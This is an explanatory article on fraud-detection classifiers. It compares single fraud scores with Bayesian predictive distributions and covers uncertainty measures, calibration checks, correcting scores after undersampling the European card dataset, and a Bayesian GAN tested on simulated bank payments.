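# Single Scores and Bayesian Predictive Distributions in Fraud Detection

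## How a fraud score is produced and what a predictive distribution adds

Banks, payment companies and insurers try to pick out fraudulent payments or claims from a much larger number of honest ones. They do much of this with classifiers, programs that learn from past cases labeled fraudulent or genuine and then give each new case a fraud score between 0 and 1. The score is usually a point estimate, meaning it comes from one fitted version of the program. A Bayesian classifier keeps many versions that fit the past cases about equally well and scores the new case with each of them. The average of those scores serves as the overall probability of fraud, and their spread shows how much the result depends on which version is used.

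Fraud is rare among card payments. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, about 17 million of the 111 billion payments made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area were fraudulent. That is 0.015%, or roughly one payment in 6,500. The rate was higher for remote payments, such as online purchases, at 0.068%. Fraudulent card payments totalled €1.3 billion that year.

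### From a payment to a decision

Suppose that someone buys a pair of headphones online. The payment company turns the purchase into a list of numbers, the features, written x. They might include the amount, the hour, the time since the card's last payment and the distance between the billing and delivery addresses. A neural network takes in this list. Each unit in its first layer multiplies every feature by a number called a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Later layers do the same with the outputs of the layer before. The last layer produces a single number z, which may be large or small, positive or negative, and a sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

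σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a fraud score of 0.50, a z of −0.85 gives 0.30, and a z of −4 gives 0.018.

Commercial systems present the score differently. The payment company Stripe, for example, uses a scale from 0 to 99, and its *Risk setting and risk controls* describes its classic risk score as the probability that a payment leads to a fraudulent dispute or an early fraud warning. Stripe's *Fraud scores explained* describes a routine in which payments with low scores pass automatically and those with scores above a set limit are refused. Payments with scores in the middle go to a human reviewer, and some require an extra identity check.

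Where to set the thresholds depends on the costs of missing fraud and of blocking honest customers. A missed fraud costs the seller or the bank more than the stolen sum. Stripe also counts dispute fees, lost customers and payments that card issuers later decline. Cardholders bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, according to EBA and ECB figures, with shares in individual countries ranging from 12% to more than 87%. Blocking an honest customer costs the seller a sale and perhaps the customer's future business. Lowering the blocking threshold stops more fraud but also turns away more honest customers.

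The average fraudulent card payment in the European figures was €76. For illustration, we can treat that as the whole cost of approving a fraud, and assume that blocking a genuine customer costs €20 and that a review costs €5 and always finds the truth. If the probability of fraud is p, approving a payment costs €76p on average, blocking it costs €20(1 − p), and reviewing it costs €5. Approval is then cheapest when p is below about 0.07, blocking is cheapest when p is above 0.75, and review is cheapest in between. These thresholds are right only if the p produced by the classifier really is a probability and is correct.

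### One set of weights or many

To train a network, a bank starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps so that the scores of past frauds move towards 1 and those of past genuine payments towards 0. When the scores stop improving, the bank keeps the current weights and uses them to score every later payment. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) points out that this procedure typically gives only a point estimate and does not assess how much the other possible solutions vary.

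A network's trained weights are usually only one of many possible solutions. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), explains that networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights if they start from different random ones, yet most of the time they perform almost equally well. The training data therefore cannot determine which network to prefer. The choice hardly matters for an ordinary payment, because thousands of similar payments in the training data constrain the score, but two equally good networks may give very different scores to an unusual one.

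Bayesian inference deals with this by treating the weights, written w, as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. The prior, p(w), describes which weights are plausible before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood, p(D|w), measures how well a network with weights w accounts for the labels in the training data D: multiply together its score for every fraud and one minus its score for every genuine payment. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

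p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator p(D) is the numerator integrated over all possible weights. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so every practical method approximates the posterior.

The effect of the rule is easiest to see without a network. Suppose a merchant's fraud rate is unknown, and a flat prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After N payments, of which s were fraudulent, the posterior mean is (s + 1)/(N + 2), a standard result that Grefsrud and colleagues use to show what a prior does. If the only payment so far is fraudulent, the estimate is two thirds, whereas plain counting would give 100% with no indication of uncertainty. Three frauds in ten payments give a mean of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.13, and 300 frauds in 1,000 payments give 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.014. The mean barely changes,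 but the uncertainty falls to about a ninth.

For a network, the probability that a payment with features x is fraudulent (y = 1) follows from the predictive integral:

p(y=1|x,D) = ∫ p(y=1|x,w) p(w|D) dw

In words, score the payment with every possible set of weights and average the scores, counting each set in proportion to its posterior probability. Since nobody can run through every set, the usual substitute is to draw M sets of weights from the posterior, w₁ to w_M, and take a plain average:

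p(y=1|x,D) ≈ (1/M) [p(y=1|x,w₁) + … + p(y=1|x,w_M)]

The draws of the network's weights may come from a network with distributions in place of fixed weights, from randomly switching off units, or from several separately trained networks (typically five, according to Valdenegro-Toro). The individual scores are a sample from the predictive distribution, and their average is the predictive mean. The average needs no further weighting, because more plausible weights already appear more often among the draws.

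### Two payments with the same mean

Suppose five draws give payment A the scores 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32, and payment B the scores 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.80. Both predictive means are 0.30. A system that shows only the mean would treat the payments as identical and, under the costs assumed above, send both to review.

Suppose the bank had trained only one network. It would still have reviewed payment A, since any of the five scores leads to a review. For payment B, the decision would have depended on chance. With the weights that give 0.80, blocking is the cheapest action, and with the weights that give 0.02, the payment goes through. Both scores look more decisive than 0.30, and nobody could tell from either one that an equally defensible network gives nearly the opposite result. *Semi-Supervised Bayesian GANs with Log-Signatures for Uncertainty-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection*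 (Hirnschall, 2025) gives this as a reason for using Bayesian methods on card payments, noting that a point estimate may appear highly confident while the distribution behind it has a large variance.

Payment B is invented, but its split scores are a real possibility. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, identify settings in which different weights all reach low training error but correspond to separate peaks in the predictive distribution. A method that explored only one peak would give Payment B five scores near 0.03 or five near 0.70, and would not show the disagreement.

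How the networks' outputs are averaged also matters more for payment B than for payment A. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that averaging the outputs before converting them to probabilities can give different results from averaging the probabilities. Both methods give 0.30 for payment A, but for payment B, averaging the z values and then applying the sigmoid gives 0.15, half the predictive mean.

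### Measuring the disagreement

A score of 0.30 reflects two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with the right model, because payments with identical features can have different outcomes. Of 1,000 purchases with the same features as A, perhaps 300 are fraudulent. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data can reduce it. For the merchant with 1,000 payments on record, there is almost no epistemic uncertainty left, but the outcome of the next payment is no easier to predict.

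Entropy puts numbers on the distinction. For a probability p of fraud, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the predictive mean. It therefore takes the same value for any two payments with the same mean, whatever their draws look like. To separate the sources, compute the entropy of each draw and average the results. This average stands for the aleatoric part. What remains is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which stands for the epistemic part:

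mutual information = H(mean of the draws) − mean of H(each draw)

| | Payment A | Payment B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from five draws | 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.60, 0.80 |
| Predictive mean | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation of the draws | 0.014 | 0.33 |
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average entropy of the draws (bits) | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.001 | 0.42 |

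Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the outcome from learning the right weights. Learning them would barely reduce the uncertainty for payment A but would cut it roughly in half for payment B, from 0.88 to 0.46 bits. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) gives an equivalent definition, the average divergence of the individual models' predictions from their combined prediction. For payment B, the draw of 0.80 contributes most to this average because it diverges most from the mean.

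Several researchers doubt that the split is as clean as the formula suggests. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) questions both the two measures and the idea that total uncertainty is simply the sum of two parts. One objection, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats, is that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. If every fraud probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, which is one natural way to represent knowing nothing, mutual information is about 0.28 bits. Payment B scores higher, at 0.42 bits, because its draws cluster towards 0 and 1. Mutual information is highest when the draws are confident but disagree, so it is safer to use it to compare cases than to measure ignorance in absolute terms.

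A simpler method, preferred in the same 2026 paper, is to split the variance. An outcome that is either 0 or 1 and has a mean of 0.30 has a total variance of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The epistemic part is the variance of the draws, which is 0.0002 for payment A and 0.11 for payment B. The rest is aleatoric. Both methods rank the two payments the same way here.

No formula removes the dependence of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on the model and its features. Gillis and Trappenberg call the division between them a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either. If a bank starts recording which device made each purchase, two payments that used to look identical may now look different, and some of what counted as chance becomes something a model can learn.

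### Checking scores against outcomes

A predictive distribution can be wrong even though it expresses uncertainty, so its probabilities need to be tested against actual outcomes. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, 30% of the payments with a score of 0.30 should be fraudulent. Calibration has to be judged over a large group of payments, because the outcome of a single payment can't prove a score of 0.30 right or wrong.

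A reliability diagram shows how well scores are calibrated. An analyst sorts past payments into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots the share of payments in each bin that were fraudulent against the bin's average score. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. If a bin has an average score of 0.80 but only 30% of its payments were fraudulent, its point lies far below the diagonal, which means the scores in that bin are too high. Using too few bins hides such errors, while using too many makes the plot jagged because some bins contain very few payments.

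Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For each bin, take the gap between the average score and the observed share of fraud, ignoring its sign. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of cases in it:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share of fraud in bin − average score in bin|

The ECE weights each bin by its share of payments, so it can hide large errors where fraud is rare. For example, a classifier might score 1,000 of a million payments at around 0.80 and give the rest low, accurate scores. If only 300 of the 1,000 are fraudulent, the gap in that bin is 0.50, but it adds just 0.0005 to the ECE. The ECE would be close to zero even though the classifier badly overestimates the risk of the payments that lead to a block or a review. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, would be 0.50. For fraud, the reliability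 diagram and the number of payments in its upper bins are therefore more useful than the ECE.

Two other measures compare each score with its own outcome and need no bins. With y equal to 1 for a fraud and 0 for a genuine payment, the Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all cases. Log loss is the average of −ln p for frauds and −ln(1 − p) for genuine payments. Lower is better for both. Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A fraud scored 0.02 has a log loss of 3.9, against 1.2 for one scored 0.30, and the loss grows without limit as the score approaches 0. Minimising log loss on the training data is the same as maximising the likelihood, which is why banks commonly train networks with it.

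Both are proper scoring rules, which means that stating the true probability gives the best average score. Suppose 30% of a large group of payments like B are fraudulent. Scoring them all at 0.30 gives a Brier score of 0.21, while scoring them all at 0.80 gives 0.46 and at 0.02 gives 0.29.

The benefit of averaging does not depend on that assumption. For any payment and either outcome, the squared error of the predictive mean equals the average squared error of the individual draws minus the variance of the draws. This variance is 0.11 for payment B and almost zero for payment A. Averaging over weights therefore never gives a larger squared error than picking one draw at random would give on average, and it helps most where the draws disagree.

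Using a predictive distribution does not guarantee calibration. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, Valdenegro-Toro reports that averaging over random dropout runs lowered the calibration error by around 40% compared with an ordinary network, but a substantial error remained. Even calibrated scores can be useless. A classifier that gave every European card payment the score 0.00015 would match the overall fraud rate exactly. Its ECE would be zero, and its Brier score would be tiny because nearly all payments are genuine, but it could not distinguish fraudulent payments from genuine ones. A Brier score or log loss for fraud therefore means little unless it is compared with the result for this constant prediction.

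### Two properties to test separately

All of these measures test the predictive mean, so a good result is no evidence that the spread carries any information. If a bank took a well-calibrated score of 0.30, attached five arbitrary numbers that average 0.30, and called them draws, every calibration measure would be unchanged.

Comparing outcomes does not reveal the difference between A and B either. If the mean is calibrated for both kinds of payment, about 300 of 1,000 payments like A will be fraudulent, as will about 300 of 1,000 like B, and the Brier score will be 0.21 in each group. The mean is equally accurate in both groups, despite the larger spread of the B payments. The best immediate decision is also the same, because the expected costs of approving, blocking and reviewing in the example above depend only on the mean. The spread should indicate how far the score would move if the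 bank learned more. With a few hundred more labelled cases of the same kind, A's score should stay near 0.30, while B's should move, perhaps to 0.03 or perhaps to 0.70.

The spread can be tested separately from the mean. It should shrink as the training data grow and be larger for payments unlike any in the training data than for familiar ones. A separate reliability diagram for payments with a large spread is also useful, since a mean that is calibrated over all payments may still be miscalibrated for that group.

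Grefsrud and colleagues tested both properties on synthetic two-class data for which they had set the true probabilities. They compared six methods, four of which used neural networks, including an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. All six gave reasonably well-calibrated probabilities on the test sets. For points far from the training data, none of the four neural-network methods gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of evidence.

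## European card payments: when a score of 0.9 means a 1.5% chance of fraud

Many published experiments on card fraud use the same public dataset, compiled by the Université Libre de Bruxelles and the payment company Worldline. It covers 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013. To protect customers, the compilers replaced most of the original features with 28 anonymous columns of numbers, leaving only the time and amount of each payment readable. The dataset contains 492 frauds, a rate of 0.17%. That is more than ten times the 2024 rate for all European card payments, but genuine payments still outnumber frauds 578 to 1.

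One common way of training a classifier on these data produces scores that look like probabilities but are far too high. A payment with a score of 0.9 has only about a 1.5% chance of being fraudulent. This happens because the analyst discards most of the genuine payments before training.

### Why analysts discard genuine payments

A program that called every payment in the dataset genuine would be right 99.83% of the time and would catch no fraud. Learning algorithms that maximise overall accuracy tend towards this solution, as Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi point out in *When Is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?* (2015). The usual remedy is undersampling, keeping all the frauds but only a random selection of the genuine payments. To balance the two classes here, an analyst would train on all 492 frauds and 492 of the 284,315 genuine payments.

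Another reason to undersample is speed. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) note in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that datasets of rare events often contain millions of cases and that complex models take a long time to fit to them.

Balancing the European dataset discards 99.7% of it. The classifier then depends heavily on which genuine payments are kept, and another random selection may give noticeably different scores. This extra variance is a drawback in addition to the scores being wrong on average.

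### Recovering the probability of fraud

Take a large number N of payments with identical features, and let p be the true probability that such a payment is fraudulent. About Np of them are frauds, and all of these stay in the training data. Of the N(1 − p) genuine payments, only a share β stays. A classifier that fits the reduced data well therefore learns the share of fraud among the payments that remain. N cancels, and the score is

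s = p / (p + β(1 − p))

Multiplying out gives p(βs + 1 − s) = βs, so the true probability is

p = βs / (βs + 1 − s)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud:

p / (1 − p) = β × s / (1 − s)

Keeping only a fraction β of genuine payments inflates the odds of fraud by a factor of 1/β, so multiplying the odds by β corrects them. With balanced classes, β is 492/284,315, or about 0.00173. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the balanced data. Multiplying by β gives odds of 0.0156 to 1, a 1.5% probability of fraud. For a neural network, subtracting 6.36 from z, the output of the last layer, before applying the sigmoid makes the same correction.

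The table applies the formula to five scores and compares the resulting decisions, using the costs assumed earlier: €76 for a missed fraud, €20 for blocking a genuine customer and €5 for a review.

| Score after balanced training | Actual probability of fraud | Decision that treats the score as a probability | Cheapest decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.17% | Review | Approve |
| 0.90 | 1.5% | Block | Approve |
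| 0.99 | 15% | Block | Review |
| 0.999 | 63% | Block | Review |
| 0.9999 | 95% | Block | Block |

A payment that scores 0.50 is exactly as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random from the original dataset.

The formula assumes that the analyst dropped genuine payments at random, whatever their features. The probability it gives applies at the original dataset's fraud rate. If a bank used this classifier where only 0.015% of payments were fraudulent, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.9 would mean about a 0.13% chance of fraud. Synthetic frauds need different treatment because they change what a typical fraud looks like as well as how common fraud is.

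### The same order, different thresholds

The corrected probability always rises with the score, so the correction never changes the order in which a single network ranks payments. Investigators who check the 100 highest-ranked payments each day see the same 100 before and after the correction, and precision at K doesn't change either. A different classifier, trained on all 284,807 payments, may rank them differently, and perhaps better, because its training data include more genuine behaviour.

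Decisions based on costs do change unless the bank converts its thresholds to the balanced classifier's scale, where the approval threshold of 0.066 becomes 0.976 and the blocking threshold of 0.75 becomes 0.9994. Without this conversion, the bank would block a payment with a score of 0.75, even though the payment has only a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent. Blocking such a payment costs €19.90 on average, while approving it costs €0.39.

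A fixed loss of €76 is a simplification. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the programming library scikit-learn, includes a card-fraud example in which the cost depends on the amount of each payment. If a missed fraud costs the full amount and a review costs €5, a €1,000 payment is worth reviewing once its probability of fraud passes 0.5%, but a €10 payment only once the probability passes 50%. These probabilities correspond to scores of 0.74 and 0.998 from the balanced classifier, so no single cut-off on the raw score is right for both payments.

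Some analysts instead choose the cut-off that maximises a standard performance measure. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) shows that the best thresholds under such measures move to extreme values as events become rarer, even when the model stays the same. A threshold based on costs, however, stays at the same probability whatever the fraud rate, and only the corresponding raw score changes.

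In *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with Calibrated Probabilities*, Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues (2014) used payments from a large European card processing company. They chose the action with the lowest expected cost for each payment and measured the money saved. They compared two ways of calibrating the scores, one of which adjusted for the changed fraud rate in the training data. Calibrating the scores and then minimising expected cost reduced fraud losses. With decisions of this kind, training on the full dataset gave significantly better results than undersampling. The company was already adopting the method when the paper came out.

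A year later, Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues derived the correction specifically for undersampling in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* (2015) and showed how to adjust the decision threshold to match. They tested their analysis on several real datasets with rare classes. The change in fraud rate caused by undersampling did not affect the ranking, but undersampling significantly affected calibration and the accuracy of the resulting decisions.

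### When the formula is not enough

The derivation assumes that the classifier fits the reduced data accurately. To test what happens when it doesn't, Phelps and colleagues simulated a million cases with known probabilities and hypothetical classifiers with different kinds of error. The average event rate was 0.22%, close to the fraud rate in the European data. The formula recovered every probability exactly for a classifier that fitted the reduced data perfectly. For a classifier that pushed its scores too far towards 0 and 1, as neural networks often do, the typical error after correction was 0.0088, four times the average probability.

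A bank can instead learn the correction from data. It sets aside labelled payments with the natural fraud rate and fits a curve from the classifier's scores to the actual outcomes. Platt's scaling, the best-known version, fits an S-shaped curve to the raw score. Phelps and colleagues prove that this can't correct a classifier that fits the reduced data perfectly, because the true relationship has a different shape. Using z in place of the score solves the problem:

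p = σ(a + bz)

The undersampling formula is the special case in which b is 1 and a is the logarithm of β, which is −6.36 here. Fitting a and b to the data also corrects scores that are consistently too extreme or too cautious. For the overconfident classifier, this reduced the typical error from 0.0088 to about 0.0004.

A more flexible curve can follow more complicated errors but needs more frauds to fit. With 100,000 calibration cases, about 220 of them events, the flexible version of Platt's scaling did no better than the two-number version for the overconfident classifier, and its typical error was more than twice as large for the perfect classifier. The European dataset has only 492 frauds to divide between training, calibration and testing, so the simpler curve is the safer choice.

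Recalibration changes the scores attached to payments but can't add distinctions that a classifier trained on 984 cases never learned. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between losses from decisions based on miscalibrated scores and losses that remain after calibration. The remaining losses arise because a calibrated classifier can still give the same score to payments with very different risks.

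Recent evidence gives little reason to undersample when a bank can train on all its data. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular method for synthesising rare cases, describes experiments from 2022 with logistic regression, a simple classifier. Undersampling made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the rare class and did not improve the ranking. It caught more of the rare cases, but moving the threshold did the same without distorting the probabilities. In 2025 simulations with other algorithms, models trained without rebalancing were calibrated at least as well as rebalanced ones in every scenario, and recalibration could not always repair the rebalanced models. The review also found that none of the 71 empirical studies it covered reported a calibration measure, so most of the literature recommending such methods could not have revealed the distorted probabilities.

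The usual measures can improve as the probabilities get worse. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared several methods on five public datasets, using two classifiers, each built from many decision trees. Undersampling raised the average F1 score, which combines the share of rare cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.530 to 0.555. It also raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.052 to 0.186. Both can rise together because F1 depends only on which cases score above 0.5, and inflated scores push more of the rare cases above that threshold.

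In Liu's most unbalanced dataset, with 70 common cases for each rare one, undersampling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this largely to the small training set of about 50 cases, because another balanced sample of that size gave almost the same result. But since both samples were balanced, the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing. Balancing alone could produce an error this large, because giving every case a score of 0.50 when only 1.4% are positive results in an ECE of 0.486.

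### What ECE can hide

In Liu's experiment, ECE detected the miscalibration because undersampling inflated the scores of ordinary cases too. When the error affects only the few payments that lead to an alert, ECE hides it because it weights each bin by its size, as in the earlier example of a million payments.

The same happens in the smaller European dataset. If a classifier scores 100 payments at 0.90, of which only 40 are fraudulent, and scores all the others accurately, the 100 payments add very little to ECE:

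(100 / 284,807) × |0.40 − 0.90| ≈ 0.0002

The ECE rounds to 0.000 at three decimal places. Raising the scores of all the other payments by 0.0002 would add about as much to the ECE as the error in the alerts does, but it would change at most a handful of decisions. The error in the alerts leads the bank to block all 100 payments with a score of 0.90, which costs €1,200 for the 60 genuine customers. Reviewing the payments instead would have cost €500.

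*EVEREST* (2026), a forecasting model tested on solar flares, was evaluated on one task with 71,625 periods without a flare and only 104 with one. A pooled expected calibration error (ECE) would almost entirely reflect the periods without flares. Calculated separately, ECE was 0.0097 for periods without a flare and 0.4236 for periods with one. However, splitting cases by outcome does not test calibration fairly. In a group made up only of flares, the observed frequency is 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 0.60 appears to be 0.40 too low. For fraud, analysts should group payments by score, which they know before the outcome.

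*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* argues that calibration measures should play no role in judging the quality of probabilities, because they ignore how well a classifier separates the classes. It recommends proper scoring rules such as log loss. That is sound advice for choosing between classifiers, but a bank whose classifier has a poor log loss still has to find out which scores are wrong. It can do so with a reliability diagram restricted to the alerts.

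### Testing the scores that trigger alerts

A useful first check is to add up the scores of the 100 highest-ranked payments and count the frauds among them. If the scores are calibrated, the sum should be close to the count. For 100 payments scored at 0.90, the sum is 90, and the count would typically differ from it by about 3 if the outcomes are independent. A count of 40 is far outside that range. Repeating the check for the top 50, 200 and 500 payments shows where in the ranking the scores become miscalibrated.

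The test set must have the natural fraud rate. On a balanced test set, the uncorrected scores could look perfectly calibrated, because the test set would contain the same distortion as the training data.

Any such check is imprecise when there are few frauds. Holding out a fifth of the European dataset leaves about 98 frauds, and a bin of high scores may contain only 20 payments. If 8 of them are fraudulent, the observed rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. The lower limit is the true rate at which 8 or more frauds in 20 payments would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which 8 or fewer would have the same chance.

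Such a bin has enough data to reject 0.90 as the fraud rate, but not enough to distinguish a true rate of 25% from one of 60%. With 40 frauds among 100 payments, the interval narrows to 30–50%. A reliability diagram for fraud should therefore show an interval for every bin.

Predicting the overall fraud rate of 0.17% for every payment in the European dataset gives a log loss of 0.0127, which is the baseline a classifier should beat. A classifier with a log loss of 0.006 cuts that by about half, while one with 0.02 is worse than the baseline. Scoring every payment at 0.50, as an uninformative classifier might after balanced training, gives 0.69.

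The Brier score is less suited to small probabilities. Phelps and colleagues also simulated a classifier whose scores were too close to 0.5. After the undersampling correction, its probabilities were typically off by 0.0014, more than half the average event rate. Yet the Brier score was 0.00213, the same to five decimal places as with the true probabilities, because squaring an error of 0.0014 gives only 0.000002. Log loss was only 1.5% higher than with the true probabilities. Phelps and colleagues warn that slight changes in either measure can reflect substantial errors in the probabilities. A direct count of frauds among the alerts is therefore still needed.

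### Why more draws do not help

Keeping many sets of weights does not remove the distortion. The posterior gives more probability to weights that fit the training labels well. If those labels come from a balanced sample, the best-fitting weights give inflated scores. Every draw then overstates the odds of fraud by the same factor of 578, apart from its own errors. Adding more data balanced in the same way would make the draws agree more closely on the wrong probability.

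Suppose five draws give a payment scores of 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. The predictive mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is only 0.014, the same as for payment A earlier. A reviewer might reasonably take this as strong evidence of fraud. After correction, the five probabilities lie between 1.3% and 2.0%, with a mean of 1.6%. The scores were close together because all five draws were based on the same altered data, so their spread could not reveal the error.

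A bank can correct the draws after training or build the correction into the likelihood. The second method adds 6.36 to z during training on the balanced sample and omits it when scoring real payments. The weights then apply to the original population without a later correction, although the posterior is still based on only 984 payments.

If the bank corrects the draws afterwards, it must do so before averaging them. Suppose one payment has scores of 0.50 and 0.999 from two draws, and another has 0.90 from both. Their raw means are 0.75 and 0.90, so the second payment looks riskier. After correction, the first payment's draws are 0.17% and 63%, which average 32%, while the second payment's are both 1.5%. If the bank averaged before correcting, it would give the first payment a probability of 0.5% and approve it instead of sending it to review.

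## Simulated bank customers: a network with distributions over its weights

A bank that undersamples discards labels it already has. A bank may also have many payments but few labels, because someone has to establish whether each payment was fraudulent. Hirnschall designed a Bayesian classifier for this situation and tested it on simulated payments from BankSim, which is based on data from a Spanish bank. The data cover about six months and 594,643 payments, of which 7,200 (1.2%) are fraudulent. Hirnschall hid most of the labels, leaving only 2,595 in the hardest test, including 29 frauds.

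The classifier draws many sets of weights for one neural network, so each payment gets a real predictive distribution instead of the invented draws used so far. It did well when labels were scarce. But it combines a new way of encoding payments, synthetic data and Bayesian sampling, and the experiments don't separate out the contribution of the sampling. There is also reason to doubt that the spread of its predictions behaves like that of a posterior.

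Hirnschall posted the first version of the work in August 2025 and published a revised version with a stricter test in the journal *Mathematics* that October.

### From a payment history to a fraud score

Customers in BankSim made between 5 and 265 payments each, at irregular intervals, but a network needs inputs of fixed length. Hirnschall therefore summarizes each customer's payments with a log-signature. Each payment becomes a point whose coordinates are its amount and the time since the previous payment. Straight lines join the points into a path, and the log-signature describes the path's shape in a fixed number of terms.

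The first terms record the total change in each coordinate. The next terms record the order of the changes as a signed area. A path that goes one unit right and then one unit up ends in the same place as one that goes up and then right, but the area is +½ for the first and −½ for the second. This can distinguish a customer whose payments became larger before they became more frequent from one whose payments became more frequent first. Later terms add finer detail, and Hirnschall stops at the fourth level. Each history is then represented by 271 numbers, including the customer's age group, gender and risk level.

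Hirnschall learns from unlabelled payments with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers and a customer's age group, gender and risk level into a synthetic log-signature. The discriminator learns to distinguish real log-signatures from synthetic ones and to classify the labelled payments. It has three outputs, for synthetic, genuine and fraudulent histories. To compute the fraud score, Hirnschall subtracts the genuine output from the fraudulent one and applies the sigmoid function to the result.

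The discriminator can use unlabelled payments to learn what real histories look like, but not what fraud looks like. The layers that learn this also feed the fraud score, so about 519,000 training histories help train the network even when only 2,595 have labels.

### A prior on the weights

Every weight has a normal prior with a mean of zero. The variance depends on the size of the layer:

variance = 2 / (number of inputs + number of outputs)

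For a layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs, the standard deviation is 0.18. The formula is a standard way to choose random starting weights, and Hirnschall used it to avoid relying on expert knowledge about fraud.

The prior makes positive and negative weights equally likely, so a network drawn from it is as likely to give a fraud probability above 0.5 as below it. The average fraud probability before training is therefore 0.5, about 40 times the simulated fraud rate. Hirnschall does not discuss this mismatch, which may matter little in practice because the published algorithm uses the prior only to set the starting weights. Its later updates lack the term that a normal prior should add to pull the weights towards zero.

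### A posterior defined by a loss

The usual likelihood needs labels. For its unlabelled payments, a GAN has only a loss that training tries to make small. Hirnschall therefore uses a general updating rule that Bissiri, Holmes and Walker proposed in 2016:

p(w|D) ∝ exp(−l(w, D)) × p(w)

Here l is the loss, and weights with a lower loss get a higher posterior probability. If l is the log loss summed over the labelled payments, exp(−l) is the likelihood, and the rule becomes ordinary Bayesian inference.

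Hirnschall's loss for the discriminator has three parts. The first rewards it for separating real from synthetic histories, the second penalises it for reacting too sharply to small changes in its input, and the third is ten times the average log loss on the labelled payments.

The formula uses an average where Bayes' rule calls for a sum, which changes how much the data count. With N labels, each counts as 10/N of an ordinary observation, so together they count as ten observations, whatever N is. This follows from the formula, although Hirnschall does not mention it.

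The table shows how much difference this makes in the earlier example of a merchant with an unknown fraud rate and a flat prior. It compares the posterior after the smallest and largest sets of labels.

| Labels | Frauds | Posterior with summed loss | Posterior with ten times the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,595 | 29 | 1.16% ± 0.21 | 9.3% ± 8.0 |
| 25,946 | 288 | 1.11% ± 0.07 | 9.3% ± 8.0 |

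The figures after ± are standard deviations in percentage points. With the summed loss, ten times as many labels cut the standard deviation to about a third. With the averaged loss, the extra labels change nothing, and the flat prior keeps the estimate far too high. A neural network is more complicated than a single fraud rate, but the same formula limits how much its labels influence the result. Taken literally, Hirnschall's posterior would not become more certain as a bank labelled more payments of the same kind.

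### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws sets of weights from the posterior, using its slope to make long moves that still end at plausible weights. Picking weights at random would almost never produce a plausible set, and making small random changes to one plausible set would explore the others very slowly.

The method treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is U(w) = −ln p(w|D), so that plausible weights lie in the valleys. One move works as follows:

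1. Give the ball a random push by drawing a momentum r for every weight from a standard normal distribution.
2. Change the momentum by half a step down the slope: r ← r − (ε/2)∇U(w), where ε is the step size and ∇U(w) the slope.
3. Move the weights by a full step: w ← w + εr.
4. Change the momentum by another half step, using the slope at the new position.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
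6. Compare the total energy, H = U(w) + |r|²/2, at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), and otherwise keep the old ones.

If the program simulated the frictionless ball exactly, the ball's total energy would stay constant and the program would accept every move. Simulating the motion in finite steps introduces small errors, and the final decision to accept or reject each move corrects for them. Over a long enough run, the program visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

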